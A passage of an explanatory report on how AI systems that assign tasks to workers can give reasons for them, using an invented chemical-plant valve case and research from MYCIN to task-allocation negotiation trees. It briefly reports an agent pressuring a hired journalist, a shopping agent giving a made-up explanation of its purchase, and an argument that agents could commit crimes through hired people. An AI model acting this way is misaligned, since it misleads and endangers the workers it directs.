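# Explaining AI-assigned tasks to workers and referring unexplained tasks to a human

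## What a worker may ask when software assigns a task

Software assigns work to people in many trades. A delivery app sends a courier to a restaurant, and a warehouse system directs a picker to a shelf. Since early 2026, people have also been able to take errands posted by AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Researchers call the wider practice algorithmic management. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (Meng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the use of automated tracking and data analysis to do what human managers used to do.

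Workers sometimes want to know why software assigned them a task. The system's builders then have to work out how to give an answer that is true and useful to the worker. They also have to decide whether to let a task go ahead when no answer is available, or hold it until a human confirms it.

### The parties

The requester is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system assigns work. The AI system turns the requester's goal into tasks and decides who gets them. The worker carries out a task as an employee, a contractor or a gig worker paid by the job. The reviewer, who might be a supervisor or the worker, can confirm or reject a held task.

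In economics, principal-agent theory describes one party (the principal) engaging another (the agent) to act on its behalf. The standard problem is that the agent knows things the principal does not. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, applied the theory to cases where the AI system is the principal and a person is the agent. They warn that if the system's rules are opaque, people can lose trust in it and work against it. On delivery platforms, much of the ignorance is on the worker's side. Meng and colleagues note that platforms hold a great deal of data about couriers but give them only minimal instructions.

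Before accepting a delivery, an Uber courier sees the expected pay, the pickup and drop-off points, and the estimated time and distance, according to Uber's *Delivery Fares Explained* (2025). These details are enough to decide whether the trip is worth making, but they don't show how the software chose this courier for the trip.

In one recent case, the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical errands. He applied for a $110 job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic and got it almost at once. The errand turned out to be a marketing stunt for a startup he had never heard of, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*. When he hesitated, Adi, the agent that had posted the job, sent him ten messages in 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*.

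### A message about a valve

A wrong task is more likely to hurt someone at a chemical plant than in a job involving flowers or takeaway meals. In an invented example, the work app on a plant technician's phone displays only this message: "Close valve 12 and silence its alarm for 40 minutes."

The worker can check the valve's numbered tag to confirm that she is at the right one. She knows from experience that the pipe carries cooling water, and she can read the pressure gauge beside the valve. She can also see that the valve is open, that nobody is working on this stretch of pipe, and that the alarm panel shows no alarms.

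The worker cannot see the other end of the pipe, and she does not know which equipment loses its cooling when the valve shuts, whether a colleague has already opened a bypass, who requested the task, or where the figure of 40 minutes came from. A crew may be about to change the seal on a pump, in which case the flow will drop and a low-flow alarm would ring the whole time about something everyone expects. But the planning software may have the wrong valve number, or an intruder may have got into it, and then that alarm is the only thing that would warn the control room of a reactor heating up. She would get the same instruction on her phone in either case, and following the second half of it would switch off the alarm that could distinguish the two.

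### What she might ask

She could want to know at least six things. The answers below are invented, like the valve. Each is true in the innocent story but leaves some question unanswered.

| Question | A true answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What is this for? | "A crew is changing the seal on pump 3." | Whether anything else depends on the same line |
| Who wants it? | "The maintenance department." | What maintenance is doing, and whether it has the right valve |
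| Why me, and why now? | "You are the nearest qualified technician on shift." | Whether anyone should close the valve at all |
| Why this way? | "The alarm would ring as soon as the flow dropped." | Who would notice a real fault in those 40 minutes |
| What could go wrong? | "A heat exchanger overheats if the valve stays shut for an hour." | Why the job is worth that risk |
| What happens if I refuse? | "The job goes to the next shift." | Whether waiting is safer than acting |

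A *purpose question* asks what a task is for and what it will bring about. An *assignment question* asks why the task went to this person at this time. The two real cases differ in which question the worker needs answered. A courier knows he is delivering someone's dinner but has trouble finding out why the job came to him. Rogers got the flower job by applying for it, but he did not know what it was for.

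Platforms try to answer the assignment question, but only to a degree. Deliveroo's help page for riders, *How and why am I offered specific orders?*, lists factors used to predict an order's timing, including the dish, the restaurant's location, the hour and the number of riders on the road. The system then plans each rider's orders using the rider's live position and expected travel time. This explains orders in general, but it would not satisfy the couriers outside a McDonald's in Ballymena, Northern Ireland, in The Guardian's *‘It’s a nightmare’* (2025). They wanted to know why someone who had only just logged on got a job while others who had waited longer did not. *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, by the campaign group Privacy International, sets out what platforms should disclose about such systems. It also asks for specific, personalised reasons for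 a decision, including which inputs would have changed the outcome if they had been different. A platform that met this demand in full would have answered the couriers. The same kind of answer would tell the technician why the app picked her, but it would not tell her anything about the pump.

"Who wants it?" is hard to answer when the employer is a program. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent that hires people usually works for a company or a developer who connected it to the marketplace, so the answer "an AI agent" doesn't identify who wants the task. The label can also mislead. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a person who was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." An artist, Peter Weiler, had offered the money to try out the site.

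A worker may ask whether he can refuse a task, and in some trades the answer can be a clear no. A delivery worker quoted in *DAIEM* (2025), a study of online selling that covers the platform Pathao Parcel, receives 20 to 30 orders a day, sometimes scattered across distant areas. He says he cannot cancel any, because his rating would drop and he would get fewer orders. A worker in that position can learn exactly what a task is for and still be unable to act on that knowledge, though he might at least report a hazard.

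### Why there may be no answer

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defines an AI system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of what it produces. On this definition, opacity comes in degrees and can differ from one person to the next. The valve message may baffle the technician but be clear to the engineer who planned the pump repair. The definition concerns systems, but a system whose workings are clear can still pass on a task without its reason. In this report, a *task* is opaque when no adequate rationale (the reason given for doing it) is available to the worker, whatever the cause. Three causes of task opacity need different remedies.

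Many assignment systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, and people may have no words for those rules. Privacy International accepts that some parameters will be hard to describe in human terms. It asks companies to admit this where it happens, to explain how they built and audit the tool, and if necessary to show examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs. *AI Agent Can't Explain* (Landymore, 2026) gives a household example, in which an investor's shopping agent bought 72 eggs. When asked why it had chosen four cartons, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the eggs line on his shopping list, but the list had no eggs line.

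**Sometimes the requester knows the reason for a task but doesn't tell the worker.** Pérez Colomé found a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, though whoever posted it presumably had one, and someone did the job. The same thing happens on a larger scale in data work, the labelling and collecting of material for training AI. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents, mostly from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, and reports that the instructions left workers uninformed about the systems their work was used for. One task offered $2.50 for a photograph of the worker's own glasses prescription. Contracts in this trade often require confidentiality. The researchers had to sign a nondisclosure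 agreement before the Argentine company let them in, and most of its terms protected clients' identities and the details of their models.

Withholding the reason for a task is sometimes defensible. For example, a plant may not want to announce a security drill to the people it is testing. But the technician can't tell whether the silence is defensible or sinister.

**A worker may have no contact with anyone who knows what the task is for.** An AI system can split a goal into pieces so small that none of them reveals its purpose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes how a system could break an objective into smaller and smaller sub-tasks until someone can check the result of each one, and mark some of them for humans. An agent may hand a sub-task to a second agent, which hands it to a third. Delegators also have a reason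 to strip out context, since a task that needs little background is easier to give to a party they do not fully trust.

Part of a task can be easy to check but impossible to understand. Anyone can verify that valve 12 is shut, for example, without knowing why it should be. Tomašev and colleagues include "clarity of intent" in their definition of good delegation, yet their list of the minimum contents of a task's final specification covers roles, resource limits, reporting frequency and required certifications but omits the task's purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this kind of delegation as a pyramid, from a user to an agent to a hired person, and argues that an agent could commit physical crimes through the people at the bottom.

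Better interpretability methods, which show what goes on inside a model, would help with the first of these causes but much less with the others. Suppose a model chose valve 12 because of a pattern in the plant's sensor readings. These methods might show which sensors mattered, and an engineer could then judge whether they should have. Full access to the mechanism may not be necessary. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* gives the example of a hiring system, where someone can understand that better reference letters raise the chance of getting the job without knowing how the system encodes that fact.

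Suppose the plant's owner is keeping a drill secret. The model may never have received the reason for the task, so it would have none to reveal. If it did receive the reason, extracting it against the owner's wishes is a question of permission. The reason may also be held by a different program. If a planning agent split "replace the seal on pump 3" into nine tasks, the program that wrote the message on the technician's phone may have no information about a pump, because the reason is in the planning agent's plan. The remedy is the clerical work of sending the purpose along with the task and keeping a record of who asked for what.

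### Flag, escalation and confirmation

A system that cannot give a reason for a task must still handle the task. A *flag* is a mark that stops a task from going ahead by default, so valve 12 stays open until someone acts. *Escalation* means passing the flagged task to a reviewer for a decision. *Confirmation* is the reviewer's decision to let it proceed. An app that notifies a supervisor while the technician is already turning the handle has not flagged the task, because the notification did not stop it.

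There is no standard way yet for an AI agent to hand over to a human. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this handover as an escalation pattern, not a settled protocol. The survey lists what agents request from people, including missing information, approval of an irreversible action, credentials and physical work. Approval and physical work may well fall to different people, and at the plant they probably should.

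Systems also differ in what triggers a flag. Guggenberger and colleagues describe a breast-screening system that refers a mammogram to a radiologist only when its own confidence is low. A planning agent could have complete confidence in its instruction about valve 12 but no reason to show the technician, and a confidence threshold would not flag that message. Tomašev and colleagues propose a trigger better suited to the valve case. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They want agents to step outside this zone when a request breaks no safety rule but is ambiguous in its context. The agent should then challenge whoever delegated the task or ask for human verification.

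Confirmation can come from the worker or from a third party. If the technician confirms, she taps a button that says she has read the instruction and will proceed. Her confirmation is useful because only she can see whether a colleague's arm is inside the machinery. But confirming doesn't tell her the purpose of the task, and she may worry that objecting would affect her rating or her shift. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in aviation and medicine on the *authority gradient*, a gap in rank or experience wide enough to keep juniors from voicing doubts about a request.

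A third party has less to lose by saying no and may have more information. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI agent Luna hired two full-time workers at a San Francisco shop, and that Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, formally employs them. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that when Luna later recommended dismissing a worker, people at the lab reviewed the decision before carrying it out. They could review the warnings Luna had issued and the extra training it had arranged over several months. The radiologist likewise has the mammogram to examine. But a shift supervisor who receives a task because it came without a reason may get only the sentence from the technician's phone, and she has nothing to check it against until she reaches someone who knows what is happening at the other end of the pipe.

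## What makes a reason adequate

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections. It used if-then rules from specialists and was one of the first programs that could respond to the question "why?" When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule that needed the fact.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which the program MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists three things it has already established (the organism's stain, its shape and how it uses oxygen), and gives the rule that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence for a particular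 family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN explains why it needs the category. The doctor can also type HOW to see where an established fact came from. For the stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered. MYCIN could give these explanations because it kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each, moving up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW.

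### Traces and justifications

A *trace* is an account of the steps a program took, and a *justification* gives the grounds for thinking those steps reasonable. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how William Clancey encountered the difference when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The program could show that it had applied this rule, but it had no record of the medical grounds, which are that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth. Some questions had no medical answer. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so the true answer to "why did you ask about this before that?" was often that somebody had typed one rule first.

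In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares a program that can't justify its steps to a cook who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is toxic at doses not far above the useful one. When the old version asked for the patient's calcium level and the doctor typed "why?", it gave a trace of its steps. It was checking sensitivity due to calcium, which was part of checking sensitivities, which was part of its top goal of beginning therapy. XPLAIN instead justified the question by explaining that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can be dangerous, so the program lowers the dose when calcium is high. The trace shows the doctor where the program is in its procedure, while the justification lets her judge whether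 the precaution makes sense for her patient.

When the technician at the chemical plant asks why she should close valve 12, she could get a trace, such as "This is step 4 of the procedure for isolating pump 3," or a justification, such as "Water would flood out when the crew opens the pump."

The old digitalis program contained no justifications because its programmers had used medical knowledge to choose the steps but recorded only the steps. Swartout solved this by having another program write the digitalis program. It started with a general goal, administering digitalis, and split it into more and more specific goals using stored medical facts and general methods. It also recorded which fact and method led to each step, and XPLAIN built its explanations from that record. A planning agent that splits a pump repair into nine tasks does something similar and could keep a similar record.

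Programmers can also write the explanations in advance. Swartout warned that they might then change the program and forget to update the text, so users would read an explanation that no longer matches what the program does. The same could happen in a work app that takes its reasons from a template.

A justification can still be irrelevant. It may show that closing a valve is a sensible step in repairing pump 3 when the message gives the wrong valve number. It may also be unrelated to how the instruction was produced. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, which need not describe the process that produced the decision.

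### What the worker is asking

Tim Miller's paper surveys more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. He wrote it because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. In his example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the asker expected her to leave the door closed, but not if the asker wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is also a reason to do that.

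"Why close valve 12?" has the same problem. If the technician means "rather than leave it open", citing the flooding answers her question. If she means "rather than valve 11, which is closer to the pump", it doesn't, because closing valve 11 might stop the water just as well. If she is asking about the alarm, the flooding is irrelevant.

Contrastive questions are easier to answer because the answer only has to give the difference between the two cases. The app doesn't need to describe the whole cooling system. But people often leave the foil unsaid. Miller suggests that a system could take the normal case as the foil. The alarm at valve 12 is normally on, so on this approach the app should explain the silencing even if the technician asks only "why?"

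Miller also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why": "how come?" and "what for?" Physics explains how come planets are round, while ball bearings are round because someone needed them to roll. A purpose question is a what-for question, but a description of how a model processed its inputs is a how-come answer, and so is a statistic. Miller gives the case of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. Similarly, a technician who is told that 94% of similar work orders include closing this valve would still not know what closing it is for.

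People also explain selectively, giving one or two causes out of many and skipping what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller reviews, participants explaining why a boy had assaulted someone after a school fight chose different causes depending on whether the listener already knew about the boy or about the circumstances. So the app can leave out that the pipe carries cooling water. Extra detail can also do harm. In another experiment, people who predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied made less extreme predictions when they also read irrelevant facts about him. A hazard warning in the middle of a page of pump specifications might lose force in the same way, though predicting grades is a very different task from closing valves.

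Finally, Miller treats explanation as part of a conversation, in which the listener can ask again or disagree. Moore and Paris (1991) had already listed this as a requirement in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. People who seek advice often don't understand the first explanation, so a system must be able to take follow-up questions or explain the point another way. An app that can send only one fixed sentence can't answer a technician who replies "which crew?"

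Miller observes that the explainer and the listener may want different things, and that a designer who mainly wants users to trust the system might do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one. Following that approach would be dangerous at a plant, because a technician operating a valve is worse off with a convincing but wrong explanation than with none.

### Whether the worker can check it

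An explanation can answer a worker's question and still leave the worker unable to tell whether it is true. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is why explanations so often fail to help people who make decisions with AI advice. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments and look for cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In five of the 29, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and all five showed this gain. Of the 24 where the explanation didn't let people check the answer, 21 showed no gain, and in the other three a gain also appeared when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory well, but it isn't an independent test because they decided for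 themselves which explanations counted as checkable, after the results had been published.

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she can trust the system blindly or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. This check can confirm the system's claim but not refute it, because a good path may exist even if the one drawn is bad. What the system should draw also depends on the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system recommends the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that exit would help little, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would let the person compare them, which is a form of Miller's point about foils.

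Most explanations in Fok and Weld's table list the inputs that counted most towards the AI's answer. Such a list can mislead, as they show with an invented film review that praises the special effects and theme but concludes that the film was terrible. A system labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The label is wrong even if the highlighted words are the ones that most influenced the model's answer.

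They therefore rank verifiability above faithfulness for a single, isolated decision. If the maze path is valid, it doesn't matter whether the system found it that way. They limit the claim to such decisions and accept that faithful explanations are useful for other purposes, such as debugging or auditing a model.

Applying the argument to assigned work takes an extra step, because the person with the maze can see all of it, while the technician can see only one end of the pipe. What she can check depends on what she knows and what she can reach, such as a drawing, a register or a colleague on the phone. Fok and Weld note that even the maze requires knowing what counts as a valid path, and someone on her first day at the plant may not know what a proper maintenance order looks like.

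### Six tests

None of these sources is about workers who receive tasks from software. The six tests below adapt their requirements to that case. The selection of tests and the parts marked as added in the last column are this report's own synthesis.

| Test | What an adequate reason does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Answers the question the worker asked, including the alternative she had in mind | Miller; Moore and Paris on follow-up questions |
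| Purpose and requester | States what the task is meant to bring about and who will answer for it | Purpose adapts Swartout on justification; the requester is added |
| Faithfulness | Reflects what actually produced the task | Moore and Paris, who call it fidelity |
| Checkability | Gives the worker something she can confirm with the means she has | Fok and Weld; the limit to her own means is added |
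| Hazards | States what could go wrong, for whom, and what would reveal it | Added |
| Time | Can be read and understood before she has to act | Adapts Miller on saying only what is necessary; the deadline is added |

MYCIN's users did not need the name of a requester, because they were doctors who had asked for the advice and were free to ignore it. A worker who gets an instruction from an app has neither asked for it nor is free to ignore it, so she needs to know who wants the task done. That name may be the only part of the explanation she can follow up by telephone. Naming "the planning agent" would not be enough, since a program cannot be held responsible for an injury.

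Hazards are on the list for a similar reason. A doctor using MYCIN already knew that antibiotics can do harm, but the technician doesn't know what is on the other end of the pipe, so she can't be expected to ask about the heat exchanger.

Faithfulness is the hardest criterion to apply because the worker can't observe it. A later section covers researchers' tests of how often the reasons language models give match what drove their output.

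### Four answers to the technician

Suppose the technician asks what the task is for and gets one of four answers:

- "The system requires it."
- A list of sensor weights: flow sensor 7 counted for 0.41, temperature sensor 2 for 0.23, and so on for another thirty lines.
- "A crew is servicing pump 3 under permit 118, which you can look up."
- "Operations wants the line shut for cleaning. The alarm would only be a nuisance, and nothing can overheat because the bypass is open."

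The permit answer is true, while the story about cleaning is entirely false. A permit here is the written authorisation that many plants require before anyone works on dangerous equipment.

| Test | "The system requires it" | Sensor weights | Permit 118 | False story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | No | No | Yes, for the valve | Yes |
| Purpose and requester | No | No | Purpose yes; requester only through the permit | Seems to |
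| Faithfulness | Yes, but trivially | Yes, if they are the model's real weights | Yes | No |
| Checkability | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hazards | No | No | No, unless the permit lists them | Seems to |
| Time | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

"The system requires it" is a placebo reason. It has the form of a reason, but the technician learns from it only that the instruction exists, which she already knew. The sensor weights contain much more information, but they show how the model arrived at the instruction ("how come?"), and she asked about its purpose ("what for?"). She could confirm the reading at flow sensor 7 and still not know whether a reading like that is a good reason to shut a valve. The same list of weights might be very useful to an engineer investigating the model.

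The false story looks better than the permit answer on several rows because it deals with the alarm, names a department and mentions overheating, while the permit answer does none of these. Counting passes is therefore a bad way to score an answer. A fluent liar, or a language model that fills a gap with something plausible, can pass every test that depends only on the wording. The other two tests are faithfulness and checkability. The technician can't tell whether an answer is faithful, so checkability is the only test she can use to distinguish the permit answer from the false story.

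The check is useful only if she makes it and the permit is detailed enough. If she opens permit 118 and finds that it lists valve 21 rather than valve 12, she has caught a wrong valve number. An intruder might instead copy the number of a real permit into a malicious message. The permit would match the pump repair and valve 12, but if it doesn't mention silencing an alarm, she has grounds to stop. If the permit is genuine and lists the valve, the alarm and the 40 minutes, then Fok and Weld's ranking applies, and the task is authorised whatever happened inside the software that sent it.

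A better answer would add two sentences: "Dana Ruiz in maintenance issued the permit. The heat exchanger overheats if the valve stays shut for an hour, so an operator is watching its temperature until the alarm is back on." The technician would then know whom to call and what protects the plant while the alarm is off. She could also ask the control room whether anyone is watching the exchanger.

### Where the tests conflict

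An answer that covered everything would take too long to read. When Clancey tried to expand the tetracycline rule, he found no natural stopping point, as each explanation led to another, from the teeth to the bones to the chemistry of how the drug binds. He concluded that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already understand. Most people stop asking when they hear about black teeth. Miller reports the same tension from a study of song recommendations, which advised designers to be sound and complete, and also not to overwhelm the user, an aim that conflicts with the first two.

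One way to manage this is to give the answer in layers, as MYCIN did when the doctor typed WHY a second time. The technician gets one or two sentences and can ask for the rest. XPLAIN also shortened its later explanations. Once it had explained the danger of low potassium, it reported only that high calcium had a similar effect. This would suit a courier with 30 orders a day, who needs no explanation of the twenty-ninth unless something about it is unusual. But hazards should stay in the top layer, because a worker who doesn't know about a danger won't ask about it.

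In an emergency there may be no time even for that. If a pipe has burst, "close valve 12 now" is a reasonable message, and the explanation has to come in training beforehand or in a review afterwards. An attacker can exploit this by making every message sound urgent. A task that leaves an alarm off for 40 minutes can probably wait two minutes for a phone call.

Confidentiality is a harder conflict because more time doesn't solve it. When a client is hiding a product from competitors, or a plant is running a secret drill, someone the worker already trusts can sometimes learn the purpose on her behalf. The message might read, "The purpose is confidential. The site safety officer has reviewed it and will confirm that if you call." This message fails the purpose test but still gives her an accountable person and something to check. Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to hide hazards, because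 a company can warn workers that a chemical burns skin without revealing its formula.

Checkability can also conflict with security, because an app that shows workers exactly which details make an order credible also shows intruders what to forge. The usual precaution is to have the worker check through a channel the sender doesn't control, such as a permit register on a separate system, rather than through a link or phone number in the suspicious message.

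### Orders without reasons

A plant manager could object that no workplace meets these tests. Warehouse pickers fetch hundreds of items a shift without being told what any of them is for. Such orders fall within the "zone of indifference", which the management website Managers-Net lists among the theorist Chester Barnard's ideas on compliance. Clancey's team found that even doctors, when asked, very often couldn't justify medical rules they believed and followed. The reasoning behind a rule is the same for every patient, so doctors don't need to repeat it each time. If good doctors work like this, the lack of a stated reason is weak evidence that a task is wrong.

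The objection is right about most tasks. Trust in a known chain of authority can often stand in for a reason. If the shift supervisor tells the technician in person to close valve 12, he gives her no more of a reason than the app did. But she recognises him, knows that such orders are part of his job and that he will have to answer for this one, and has seen that his earlier orders made sense. She can also assume that he has a reason and would tell her if she asked.

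Fok and Weld's account of reliance supports her. They argue that it is appropriate to rely on whichever party can be expected to do better, even if that party turns out to be wrong. But they add that someone who defers purely on past performance can never make the team perform better than the adviser alone. A technician who closes the valve on trust hasn't checked the instruction, so her employer can't count her tap on "confirm" as a safeguard.

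A track record is also a poor basis for trust when the new case is unlike the past ones. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which photographers rely on until they shoot in snow. For the technician, one such case is a message whose origin she can't establish. She trusts the supervisor, but an app that an intruder has taken over looks the same as one passing on the supervisor's orders.

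The doctors could not recite the grounds for their rules, but a textbook could supply those grounds. In a chain of software agents, however, each agent may simply act on the sub-task it received. The technician would then be trusting a chain in which nobody can say what the task is for.

Authority is also a poor substitute for a reason when carrying out the order would prevent people from discovering a mistake. The supervisor's word might be enough for closing valve 12, because the alarm would ring and the control room could tell her to reopen it, but it would not be enough for silencing that alarm.

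## Algorithms that answer a worker's questions

Watching a system assign work seems to be a poor way to learn its rules. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people worked with a robot on a 14-activity job. In one condition they chose their own activities, and in the other the system assigned them. The system used a simple rule based mainly on how far the person's hand was from each object, and most people got nearly the same activities in a similar order. Yet only 31% of participants could name the factors behind the assignments. Another 38% said they could not understand the rationale, and 30% had paid no attention to it.

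A worker who wants to know why she got a task will therefore usually have to ask. Several algorithms can answer her. They work best on questions about assignment ("why me?") and method ("why this valve?"). They are much less useful when she asks what the task is for, because each starts from a list of tasks, a goal or a scoring rule that it does not explain.

### Why me and not my colleague?

*'Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a program that divides tasks among a team's members and answers anyone who objects to their share.

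The program starts with n people and m tasks, none of which people can split between them. Each person i has a cost Cᵢ(t) for each task t. The cost reflects the person's skills and preferences, and it is infinite for a task the person can't do. The cost of a whole allocation o to person i is the sum of these figures over the tasks that person would get:

Cᵢ(o) = Σ Cᵢ(t), for every task t that o gives to person i

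A separate function gives the allocation's cost to the team, such as the cost of poor work. With n people and m tasks, there are nᵐ possible allocations, so two people and five tasks give 32.

The program chooses among them by simulating a negotiation, in which it makes the first offer. If anyone refuses, the next person proposes the remaining allocation that is least burdensome for them, and this continues until everyone accepts an offer. Nobody may repeat an earlier offer, and the burden of each allocation rises with every round, which discourages stalling.

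The program solves this game by backward induction. It begins with the last offer anyone could make, works out what each person would do, and then steps back one offer at a time. A person accepts an offer if it is no worse for them than the outcome they expect from further talks. When the program reaches the first offer, it has an allocation that everyone should accept, because it calculates that holding out would leave them worse off. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means nobody could do better by changing their move at any point in the game, including points the players never reach.

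Real workers may still object, since they know their own costs but have only a rough idea of their colleagues'. They also can't think through every possible allocation, so the program assumes that a worker considers only those that move one task to someone else. That gives m(n − 1) alternatives, or five in the two-person case. The researchers chose this limit as a starting point because they found no research on how far people reason about such allocations.

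When a worker makes a counter-proposal, the program reruns the negotiation from that proposal, using everyone's true costs and leaving out its own original offer. It then shows her the sequence of offers and refusals, called a negotiation tree. The tree ends in an allocation that costs her at least as much as the one she objected to.

In the researchers' example, the program must divide five tasks between person 0 and person 1. It writes an allocation as a string of five digits, one for each task, and each digit gives the person who does that task. The program offers 01001, so person 0 does tasks 1, 3 and 4, and person 1 does tasks 2 and 5. Person 1 thinks task 5 is a lot of work by itself and proposes 00001, which would leave her with only that task. The program's reply has three steps:

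| Step | Who proposes | Allocation | Person 1's tasks | Person 1's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | Program | 01001 | 2 and 5 | 1.300 |
| Reply, step 1 | Person 1 | 00001 | 5 | 0.800 |
| Reply, step 2 | Program | 00011 | 4 and 5 | 0.877 |
| Reply, step 3 | Person 0 | 01011 | 2, 4 and 5 | 1.377 |

The costs before any increase for delay come from an earlier version of the paper, *'Why not give this work to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020). Its cost table numbers the two people 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The figures above come from the table's first row, which fits someone who finds task 5 the hardest. The second row gives different figures in the same order.

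Someone refuses each of the first two proposals in the reply, and everyone accepts the third, which would give person 1 task 4 on top of both her original tasks. She can see that this is worse without looking at the costs. The earlier steps are harder for her to check, because she has to believe that person 0 would refuse 00011, and nobody has asked him.

Zahedi and colleagues sketch a proof that the program can always find such a reply. If a counter-proposal led to an outcome that was better for the worker and acceptable to everyone else, the program would already have chosen that outcome. The argument assumes that the program has the right costs, and the researchers set aside deception and deliberate misallocation. If those costs don't account for a worker's bad knee, the program can give her a logically valid but misguided argument that she should carry the boxes. The researchers suggest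 that a reply could start a conversation in which workers supply preferences the program lacks, but they leave this for future work.

Replies can also get long. In simulations with two people and five projects, the longest reply had eight offers out of a possible 31. Less accurate information about colleagues led to longer replies, as the researchers had expected, but only for workers who underestimated their colleagues' costs. Workers who overestimated them saw no point in objecting, because they expected a refusal. With four people and four tasks, the average reply had roughly 25 offers, about a tenth of the maximum of 256, even for a worker who knew all her colleagues' costs. That is far more than a courier could read between deliveries.

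### What students made of the replies

The researchers ran two studies in which students imagined being one of two people sharing a job. In the first, 38 students considered a restaurant meal with three tasks and a class project with five. They could call the program's allocation fair or choose a counter-proposal from a short list. About 84% called the allocation fair for the meal, and about 86% did for the class project.

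The students who objected then rated three replies. One was a placebo reason, which stated only that the others would reject the counter-proposal and that it would not ensure a good result for the team. Another listed everyone's costs, and the team's, for every allocation. The last was the negotiation tree. *‘Why didn’t you allocate this task to them?’* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2023), a short version of the paper, gives the average scores out of 5:

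| Reply | Kitchen: easy to understand | Kitchen: convincing | Class project: easy to understand | Class project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo reason | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Full list of costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation tree | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

For the class project, the placebo reason was the easiest reply to understand but the least convincing, while the tree was the hardest to understand but the most convincing. A company that asked workers only whether an explanation was clear could choose the placebo.

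These averages come from only about six students who objected in the kitchen case and about five in the class-project case, judging by the percentages. The replies differed statistically significantly in how convincing they were (p = 0.001), but not in how easy they were to understand. In the kitchen case, the tree was no more convincing than the full list of costs. All the trees were correct by the program's figures, so the study can't show whether a wrong tree would have convinced the students just as well.

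In the second study, 40 graduate students considered writing a paper with a more senior student. The program assigned them the introduction and the main contribution, and assigned their colleague the literature review. Twenty-two called this fair, 15 wanted to hand over the introduction, and three wanted to hand over the main contribution. These last 18 saw only the negotiation tree, and most found it understandable and moderately convincing. Six found it slightly convincing or not convincing at all, mostly because they couldn't follow the cost calculations. Some thought the program had ignored the quality of the paper, although the tree included it.

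Some of the students who accepted the allocation had doubtful reasons. A couple assumed that their colleague was as skilled as they were at every task, and concluded that they had been given about half the work. So a worker who doesn't object may have guessed wrong about her colleagues.

### Correcting the worker's picture

The negotiation tree applies *model reconciliation*, an idea from research on automated planning. A good plan can look wrong to someone whose model of the situation differs from the planner's. To explain the plan, the planner finds the smallest correction to that person's model that makes the plan look right.

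Let M be the planner's model, which contains the facts of the situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. Let H be the planner's estimate of the person's model. Suppose a plan is optimal in M, meaning that no plan reaches the goal at a lower total cost. An explanation is a set of changes to H, each of which makes part of H match M, such that the plan is also optimal in the corrected H. A minimal explanation is the smallest such set.

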